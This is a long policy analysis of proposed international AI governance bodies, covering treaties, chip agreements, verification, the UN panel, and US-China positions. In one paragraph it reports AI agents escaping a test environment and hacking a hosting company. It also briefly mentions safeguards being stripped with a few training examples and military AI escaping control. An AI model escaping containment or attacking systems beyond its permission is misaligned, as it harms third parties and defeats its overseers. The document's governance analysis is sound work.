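An agency can also last for decades without achieving much. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found that 140 of the 534 international organisations (26%) in a dataset going back to 1815 had died. The share was 10% among major organisations, which had many members, strong institutions or a large staff, and 33% among minor ones. Gowan (2025) cites another count, in which two-fifths of 561 organisations had closed.

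Dijkstra and Debre explain why large organisations tend to survive. Replacing one is expensive and uncertain, so members may tolerate poor performance. Members may also give an organisation's staff and procedures a new purpose when the old one disappears. Officials can look for new tasks or resist attempts to close the organisation. These advantages do not guarantee survival. For example, governments dissolved the League of Nations after deciding it was worth replacing.

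Dijkstra and von Allwörden (2025), in *The Survival of International Organizations*, conclude from six cases and more than 100 interviews that how officials respond to a threat depends partly on the quality of their leadership, the organisation's structure and its outside allies. Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, find that some withdrawals speed an organisation's death, but that the exit of a dominant regional power can lead to reform or even bring countries back.

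An organisation's survival is weak evidence that it is useful. Dijkstra and Debre cite research by the political scientist Julia Gray, who found that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning. The rest were dead or were "zombies" that continued to operate without making progress on their mandates.

Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, proposes tracking an organisation's meetings and output against its past record. Regular meetings with little output usually indicate stagnation, though they can also precede a revival. For example, the body that administered American aid to Europe under the Marshall Plan lost its main purpose in the 1950s, but its members kept meeting and in 1961 turned it into the OECD. Gray cautions that even a busy organisation may achieve little.

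Gray also distinguishes weak political demand from a lack of capacity, because more staff cannot help an agency whose members do not want it to act. The Seabed Authority meets regularly but has no mining rules, largely because its members disagree about whether mining should happen. The OPCW's cash shortage limits its capacity, but if a major contributor keeps paying late, the shortage may also reflect weak demand.

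## Proposed international AI bodies and the agreements they would rest on

No international body can yet inspect an AI company, so proposals for one can't be judged on a track record. Their legal basis is easier to assess, because readers can check whether each proposal specifies which agreement would create the duties, what the body could do and which states would have to consent.

In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The agency they proposed would inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict how companies used those systems. A month later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

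Neither call specified an underlying treaty. Without one, an AI agency would depend on invitations to inspect, like the IAEA before the NPT. It would probably be weaker than the IAEA was then, because the IAEA could offer nuclear assistance on condition of inspection, while AI companies buy their chips from private suppliers.

### Certifying governments

Robert Trager, who studies international governance at Oxford, and his colleagues offered a more detailed plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Under their system of jurisdictional certification, an international organisation would judge whether each state regulates its AI companies adequately, much as ICAO does for airlines. Members would ban imports of goods made in uncertified states with the help of AI, and would stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to those states.

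National law would impose both the companies' duties and the trade limits. Governments would only have to let outsiders assess their rules and regulators, and no foreign inspector would enter a company's offices. But the organisation would then learn about companies mainly from the governments that regulate them, and some of those governments might prefer to protect a national champion.

The plan covers only civilian AI. The Chicago Convention also excludes military aircraft, but the exemption matters more for AI. An unsafe fighter jet mostly endangers its own crew, while a military AI system that escaped its developers' control could do damage abroad.

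### An inspecting agency and a chip agreement

Belfield proposes an agency and a separate agreement, just as the IAEA is separate from the NPT. His International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor national rules, promote research and share AI's benefits. The Secure Chips Agreement would make imports of the most advanced AI chips conditional on certification by the agency.

He starts with duties that governments would impose on companies at home. A company would notify its government before a very large training run and later submit a risk assessment. It would protect its models from theft, report how it used its biggest data centres, and let independent testers examine a model before release. The agency would grow out of cooperation among national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and would begin inspecting data centres only in its last phase.

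Belfield also describes how auditors could check a data centre without seeing a company's work. They would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. He also suggests a registry that gives each chip a unique number, followed by records of every owner and random audits.

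This scheme depends most on the consent of the few states that export chips and chipmaking machines. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. The agreement he proposes is therefore closer to the rule the nuclear suppliers adopted in 1992 than to the NPT pledge not to build weapons.

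Belfield expects the whole structure to take years or decades. He also assumes that better AI will keep requiring huge concentrations of chips, and acknowledges that his scenarios would be much less compelling if companies found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training across many small sites.

### A treaty with the power to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals before making its own. Most of the earlier proposals would regulate any model whose training used more than a set number of calculations, but the proposed limits vary enormously. For scale, Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations.

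| Proposal or law | Threshold (calculations) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | 1/20,000 |
| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ | 1/200 |
| Trager and colleagues' certification plan | 10²⁴ | 1/20 |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ | 1/2 |
| European Union's AI Act | 10²⁵ | 1/2 |
| President Biden's 2023 executive order | 10²⁶ | 5 times |

Some proposals add higher thresholds. Under Tolga Bilge's treaty, only a joint international laboratory could train models using more than 10²³ calculations, and no one could use more than 2.5 × 10²⁵.

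As training methods improve, models trained with less computation than a fixed threshold can become more capable. Suppose the number of calculations needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After five years, a run of 10²⁴ calculations would produce a model that once needed 32 times as many, or 3.2 × 10²⁵. Some of the proposals therefore have states review the threshold every year or every few months. To change it that often, the treaty would need a procedure like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, which bind every party without a new round of ratification.

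Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of every model above a threshold, and of its developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty is conditional in that companies could continue development until the network reached that judgement.

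This power would be unusual, since even IAEA inspectors do not have it over nuclear plants. A state joining the treaty would have to accept that foreign officials could help stop one of its most valuable companies, possibly to the advantage of a competitor abroad.

The network would also have to make decisions based on weak evidence. A model's score can change significantly when testers reword a question, and Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of this uncertainty. Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it could help non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide evidence of safety. Weak evidence would let development continue if regulators had to prove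 danger, but would stop it if developers had to prove safety. Two governments that agreed on the same audits could therefore still disagree about almost every result if they assigned the burden of proof differently.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most restrictive of these texts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), drafted by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. The agreement would stop the development of more capable general AI until it could proceed safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, a twentieth of what GPT-4 used, and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴.

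The draft treats chips much as the NPT treats uranium. States would have to find and register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, and move it to a monitored site. Inspectors would check how the chips were being used. The treaty would also forbid research that made superintelligence easier to build or compliance harder to verify. Such research may need only a few people and modest equipment, so inspectors would have to rely more on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence than on counting chips.

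The draft also provides for action against states that try to build superintelligence, including states outside the treaty. Members could start with trade restrictions and go as far as sabotage or force. The members' consent would not make this lawful, because a treaty cannot bind a non-party and the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The paper acknowledges that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

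| Proposal | Source of the duties | What the body could do | Consent it needs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues (2023) | National laws meeting agreed standards | Certify states | States with large markets or important suppliers |
| Belfield | National laws and a chip agreement | Certify states; later inspect data centres | States that export chips and the machines to make them |
| Scholefield and colleagues | One treaty | Oversee audits of companies; pause development | States where frontier companies work |
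| Scher and colleagues (2025) | One treaty | Monitor chips and training; inspect sites | The United States and China |

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The bodies governments have created are much more modest. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

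The panel summarises evidence and does not prescribe policy. It published its first report shortly before governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva in July for the first dialogue. In interviews reproduced in allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Rein Tammsaar, an Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the dialogue, said frontier developers are concentrated in two countries, leaving other countries with many questions.

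On 21 September the panel released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Guterres encouraged AI companies to engage with the panel. Their cooperation is voluntary, because the panel has no right to demand a company's data or enter its premises, and no state has promised to admit the panel.

A scientific panel can have influence without inspectors. The Montreal Protocol's expert panel does because the parties use its advice when they tighten binding limits. The UN's AI panel has no such limits to advise on, so its findings have an effect only if governments act on them separately.

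### The Call for Control

On the same day as the panel's brief, Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched a joint statement in New York. It followed several alarming incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

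*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes three requests. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to expertise. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution", starting from existing arrangements. This institution would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI passed certain capability thresholds.

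Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Testing would be mandatory only where a national law required it.

The first 22 signatories were leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, together with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. The signatories still have some influence over chip supply,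 since the Netherlands is home to the chip-machine maker ASML.

Support for the statement grew during the autumn. More than 30 leaders had endorsed it by the end of October, according to a summary of LaForge and Orr's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Caleaeuropeana.ro's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026) reports that Støre and Stubb held an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries on 28 October. Experts from interested states will now discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*.

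The Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch considers this a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws, such as those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. His point about speed is strong, but national enforcement would not help a country whose neighbours let their companies take risks.

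### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

French President Emmanuel Macron launched another statement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies backed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. All six countries except France had been among the first signatories of the Nordic statement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not.

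Unlike the Nordic statement, the French announcement contains promises from some of the companies that build frontier AI. They promised to permit some independent testing, warn others early about dangers and shut systems down when they go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). A company can withdraw its promises without any government's permission.

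Britain plans to seek an agreement in a forum to which the United States and China both belong. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four proposed guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
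- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement does not mention a treaty or a new agency. G20 leaders normally issue political statements by consensus. The Compact could therefore include both AI powers, but either could insist on weaker language.

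### What the United States and China have said

On 20 September, days before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI, The Jakarta Post reported. After that meeting, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

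Neither the United States nor China has publicly accepted a duty that an international body could check. Chatham House argues that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both at present. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no reason to let an international agreement constrain them. China cannot accept outside access to its confidential models and training methods.

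Distrust adds to the problem. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, questions whether the American government would accept a freeze without being able to verify China's compliance, and whether China would pause while American companies were ahead. China's concern resembles the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan, which would also have preserved an American lead.

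In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander therefore recommend avoiding arms control for now. They propose that technical experts compare methods for testing models and handling threats such as cyberattacks, in talks kept separate from disputes over chip exports. These exchanges could later grow into a wider network. They would also give each side a better idea of what the other can measure, which any verification agreement would need.

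National law could also create the missing duties. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* describes rules that the heads of leading American AI companies proposed in June and July 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing of large models and a regulator with the power to block their release. The article criticises this approach for having "no treaty, no charter, and no vote". Still, a law of the kind Amodei proposed would give an international certifier something to assess.

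### A summit declaration or a binding treaty

Trager wrote in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026 that he sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He instead proposes a standards body that governments could found within months through a declaration by leaders or ministers, the way the G7 founded FATF.

The body would adopt standards, and its members would write them into national law. The standards might require outside safety evaluations and prohibit models that pose serious biological risks. They might also allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict oversight, and require that people be able to stop it. The body would certify states that met the standards and publicly identify those that did not. Members would exchange AI technology only with certified states.

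This is close to the certification plan that Trager and his colleagues published in 2023. The body would have no right to inspect companies. Trager argues that it could find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents by reading American law, without sending anyone to California. To monitor compliance, it could use data from companies that supply computing power and information that developers agreed to share.

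A law's existence is weak evidence that anyone enforces it, as ICAO and FATF both learned. Data from computing companies would be a better check, but a government that wanted to hide a training run could order those companies to leave it out.

The best argument for starting informally is speed. FATF issued its first rules within a year, while the test-ban treaty is still not in force after thirty years. A declaration needs no vote in the US Senate, and a state that refuses to join cannot stop the others from starting. Members can also revise standards when a new kind of model appears. China would not have to show its models to foreign inspectors, which removes one of the objections Chatham House identifies. Trager expects both the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do.

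Others want binding rules. Kumari reports in *UN rights chief warns unchecked AI can pose 'existential risk' to humanity* that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has called for them, along with independent verification. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, said after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul that governments could not leave safety to voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries. She called for "binding, globally agreed regulations", according to The Elders, the group of former leaders she chaired.

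In September 2026 Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, argued in *Time* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI (*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*). In November Robinson went further, saying that AI had "gone far enough" and calling for a pause (The Journal's *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*).

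The strongest case for a treaty comes from the history of other agencies. FATF was backed by binding UN conventions, and treaties established ICAO and the IMO, the other two agencies Trager uses as models. AI has no equivalent treaty. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit the training of frontier models.

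A political promise is also easy to abandon. The United States left the 2015 Iran deal without having to withdraw from a treaty. Treaties have exit clauses, but a state that uses one must usually give notice, and any national laws it passed remain in force until it repeals them. More importantly, a declaration does not give inspectors a legal right to enter a data centre. If the main danger is a secret training run, a body that reads laws and receives company data may miss it, just as IAEA inspectors missed the buildings next door at Tuwaitha.

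Whether to start with a treaty or an informal declaration depends on what the body is for. Shared test methods and incident reports do not require a right to enter facilities, and waiting for a treaty would only delay them. But under a ban on certain kinds of training, each side would want proof that the other was obeying. An informal start might make that proof harder to secure if governments treated the new body as sufficient and lost interest in negotiating further. Its founders could reduce this risk by setting a date for treaty talks in the declaration.

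More than 200 prominent people proposed a similar sequence in a 2025 call for "red lines", limits that AI must never cross. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, they wanted nations to draft the red lines, scientists to publish standards that others could verify, international forums to endorse the limits by 2026, and states to eventually negotiate a treaty. By early December 2026, neither the Nordic statement nor the Paris Call had set a specific limit on what companies may build. The next opportunities are Britain's G20 presidency and an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, where LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive with a common list of red lines.

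## Whether states would join and stay in an AI body

Joining a body that could check what happens in data centres would commit a government to much more than signing a G20 statement on AI safety. Each government would weigh what it would lose by joining against what it would lose by staying out, and the balance depends largely on its country's place in the AI industry. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply chips, or the machines and materials for making them, that buyers cannot easily get elsewhere. Most other states mainly import AI.

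The table applies the joining condition to each group as things stood in December 2026.

| State | Main costs of joining | Main benefits | Exclusion cost | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Limits on its companies; exposure of their secrets | Evidence that China is holding back | Small | Yes to shared tests and incident alerts; no to outside control of training |
| China | Foreign access to its models; a permanent second place | Evidence that the United States is holding back | Almost none, since chip controls apply either way | Yes to a body of equals; no to intrusive inspection |
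| Chip suppliers | Lost sales; Chinese or American retaliation | Shared rules on exports | Large only if the United States joins | Follow the United States |
| Importers | A law and a regulator; possible American retaliation | Access, money and a say in the rules | Large if suppliers make access conditional | Yes, unless the United States objects |

### The United States

The United States can already restrain its own companies. In June 2026 its Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Leicht points out in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States may want factories, military bases or help with export controls from other countries, but does not need them to regulate AI.

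An international body could give the United States evidence that China was observing the same limits, which American law cannot do. How much that evidence matters depends on how dangerous American leaders think AI is, and President Trump has sounded unworried. Before Xi's visit in September 2026, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence, his term for AI, "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). After the visit, he said that the United States was at least a year ahead, would not be "putting on brakes" and was "not looking to open it up" to China, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

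The United States would lose little at present by staying out. It would lose more if many countries barred uncertified American models, or if Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers applied a chip agreement to American buyers. But the American government has shown at the IMO that it will threaten countries that support a rule it dislikes.

The United States would probably accept a body that compared test methods and passed on warnings, because it is already discussing both with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

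### China

For China, a freeze now would preserve the American lead. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will ship 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Its output is equivalent to 23 million of its older H100 chips, and Huawei's to 880,000, less than 4% as much.

This shortage would give other states leverage over China only if the United States offered members better chips. Otherwise, American export controls would apply to China whether or not it joined, so it would lose nothing more by refusing. FATF has a similar problem with Iran and North Korea, which have already lost most of their banking links.

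Even if the United States made such an offer, China might not want to depend on it. Iran lost its sanctions relief while it was complying with the 2015 deal. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent says Chinese companies have placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, as they try to develop their own. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had also brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power.

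Chinese leaders say they want AI under control. At the White House in September, Xi raised AI before any other subject. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. In Shenzhen in November, Xi proposed that the two countries work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China would probably join a body that treated it as an equal and did not ask to see its models.

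### The chip suppliers

Each of the four suppliers controls a different step in making advanced chips. closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026) estimates that the Netherlands makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and that Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge chips. It also estimates that South Korea has about 88% of the market for the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan more than 90% of the market for photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing circuits. These figures are rough, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip.

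Limits on frontier training would cost these supplier states little directly, since the leading developers are elsewhere. A chip agreement would reduce their sales and might provoke China, which restricted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, after the United States raised tariffs in 2025. In return, the suppliers would get agreed rules instead of repeated American requests to tighten their exports.

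A sole supplier can withhold its product without losing business to a rival, at least until the buyer learns to make it. The Netherlands could therefore do more alone than a maker of CFCs could. But TSMC's customers include Nvidia, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, so these three are unlikely to enforce an agreement against American companies. If the United States joined, they would have strong reasons to follow. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because it cannot join United Nations treaties, though it already applies the Montreal Protocol's controls without being a party.

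### States that import AI

Most countries have no frontier developers to restrain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the sites from which companies rent out computing power, and that only 30 of those offer the type of chip AI needs. For the rest, joining would mainly mean passing a law and paying for a competent regulator. Thailand's experience with aviation suggests this can take years.

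Importers would expect better access to AI in return. Chatham House finds that many developing countries put access to computing power and data ahead of writing their own rules, and that worry about access has made middle powers less willing to pursue strict governance. The United States could therefore easily draw importers into a body by supporting it, or scare them off by opposing it. The more than 30 leaders who have endorsed the Nordic statement took little risk because it does not bind them.

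Some importers matter to an AI body because chips pass through their territory. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Without Malaysia's cooperation, an agency tracking chips would struggle to find out where they went.

### Conditions on chips, cloud services and models

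*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that states could make access to AI technology or computing power conditional on participation. The United States would control most of that access, because it designs the leading chips and its companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

What a state lost by leaving would depend on what it had received. A chip works for years after delivery, so the state could keep using it, as North Korea kept the nuclear technology it had acquired as a member of the NPT. A cloud company could cut off a customer the same day. AI companies can also block whole countries from models that run on the companies' servers. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini were all unavailable in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Syria.

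Users download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, so nobody can recall them. A state that lost access to American services could use one instead. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards smugglers, foreign providers and models that nobody monitors. Open-weight models therefore reduce, but do not eliminate, what a state loses by being excluded. It still needs chips to run them for millions of people, and if it cannot train its own, it depends on foreign developers to keep releasing new ones.

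The power to withhold chips will probably last several more years. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, partly because China is unlikely to produce its own advanced circuit-printing machines before then. The advantage in memory is shorter-lived. Epoch expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, so South Korea, which supplies memory, may lose its influence over China before the Netherlands, which supplies the circuit-printing machines. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world computing power will rise from around 11% to around 15% by 2031.

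A chip shortage in 2026 has increased American influence over buyers, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). But it also makes chips harder to offer as a reward for joining, because American companies want every chip the government would reserve for a new member.

### A pooled market

Importing states can use access to their customers as an inducement. LaForge and Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU jointly demand testing before release and independent audits from any company that wants to sell to them. These demands could put pressure on American companies without the US government's consent.

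Such a threat is less believable than the Montreal Protocol's. A country that refused to import CFC refrigerators from countries outside the treaty protected its own manufacturers, who had switched to substitutes. If Brazil barred a leading AI model, its businesses would lose a tool that their foreign competitors still had, and few Brazilian developers would gain. Chatham House also notes that other countries have not yet followed the EU's AI rules the way they followed some of its earlier regulations, and that fear of an American backlash has made the EU more cautious.

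Governments that jointly threatened to shut an AI developer out of their markets would be more likely to succeed if they asked for little. A developer that already pays for outside tests would probably accept one more audit to keep several hundred million customers. It would be much less likely to abandon its next model. The group could therefore secure common tests and incident reports but would struggle to enforce a limit on training. Its influence would last only while its members stayed together, and a company could try to split them by offering early access to the first government to leave.

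### Sharing benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things that AI powers could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips, data and expertise; access to finished models; and money from company profits or taxes. Some supporters want to reduce poverty or help poorer countries develop their own AI. Others want to win allies or reward states for accepting safety rules. These aims can conflict, because a reward for joining has to exclude countries that do not join, including poor ones that aid against poverty should reach.

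Access to models is a weak reward when companies already sell it almost everywhere. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that billions of people could still miss out on AI's benefits, so subsidised access or local computing centres might appeal more. But resources for building AI can increase the danger. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which giving technology to a lagging country encourages it to race, because it has a better chance of winning.

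Offering states money avoids that problem, though nobody has offered much. An American-led partnership pledged $100 million in 2024 to expand poorer countries' access to AI, which is less than the ozone fund's first three-year budget even before adjusting for inflation. The ozone fund also covered costs that could be measured, while an importer with no frontier developers gives up little that anyone could price.

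Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that had planned around shared technology could end up more vulnerable if the provider withdrew it, and that a powerful state might threaten withdrawal to extract other concessions. A fund that collected money in advance and gave recipients half the votes, as the ozone fund does, would reduce both risks.

A harder problem is that the United States and China both offer AI assistance to gain influence. A government that dislikes the safety conditions attached to one offer can turn to the other. This was less of a problem for the NPT because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted other states to join.

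### Assurance that a rival is holding back

Chips and money can attract importers, but the United States and China would want assurance about each other. Whether assurance is enough depends on how much they fear losing control of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the country in the lead gains 4 units and its rival loses 4. A government that fears AI a lot expects each country to suffer 6 units of harm if one of them races to build more powerful systems, and 8 if both do. A government that fears AI only a little expects 2 and 3.

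| Fear of AI | Choice | Result if the rival holds back | Result if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| High | Race | −2 | −8 |
| Low | Hold back | 0 | −6 |
| Low | Race | 2 | −3 |

When fear is high, a government does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is holding back or racing. Two such governments could trust an agreement without penalties if each could see that the other was obeying it. When fear is low, a government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Even perfect inspection would not stop it from racing, so the agreement would need a penalty larger than the gain of 2.

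If one government fears AI much more than the other, the less fearful one will race and the other will follow. Leicht's main objection is similar. He argues that people who design AI treaties assume a solution exists and only has to be found, even though the major powers' interests differ and governments disagree strongly about how important AI will be. A treaty's wording cannot make a government more afraid. But governments' beliefs can change, and inspection becomes much more valuable when they do.

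### What inspectors could count, and what they might reveal

Big data centres are hard to hide. Scholefield and colleagues list several ways to find them or trace their equipment, including satellite and infrared images, electricity use, customs data and financial records. Without inspectors, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An agreement that covered only the largest sites could start with this kind of evidence, so members would have to reveal little.

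Counting individual chips is harder. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. Epoch estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China in total. Its middle estimate is about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. A registry could reduce this uncertainty for new chips, but it would start with no record of where many existing chips are.

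Chip counts also miss better training methods, stolen copies of a model, and small changes that make a model dangerous. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20. An agreement on chips could reassure a government that its rival was not secretly training a giant model, but the government would learn little about what the rival's existing models could do.

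Inspectors would need closer access to learn that, which makes joining riskier for states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* acknowledges that states may fear losing secrets to adversaries and suggests information security rules as a partial remedy. According to Leicht, even a model's size or the amount of computation behind it can be worth keeping secret. The greatest fear is theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Unlike a uranium plant, which a visitor cannot carry away, weights can be copied, and whoever copies them has the model.

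Scholefield and colleagues discuss limiting this danger by having national institutes test the models that companies develop in their own countries and accept one another's results. That might work between Britain and the United States, but the American and Chinese governments would each have to believe the other's institute, which requires the trust they already lack. Past cooperation on nuclear safety had the same difficulty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a study by Jeffrey Ding, which found that sharing more complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

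### Companies, speed and disputed danger

Private companies have influenced treaties before. American chemical makers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which protected their exports and banned weapons they did not sell. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs once it had made progress on substitutes. A limit on frontier AI, by contrast, would restrict its developers' main product, for which they have no substitute.

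These companies also have far more money than the officials who would check them. Chatham House notes that in 2023 Britain committed £100 million to its AI institute for two years, less than major developers spend in a week. An agency with a budget like the OPCW's would have trouble hiring people who understand the newest models. It might depend on the companies for staff, computing power and explanations of their systems.

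But some developers might welcome a common limit. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an AI diplomacy group, writes in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times) that nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds at which a model would require extra caution. They have no common benchmark, and he says they move their thresholds because they fear losing their competitive advantage. A company that would slow down if its competitors did has a reason to lobby for a rule that binds them all.

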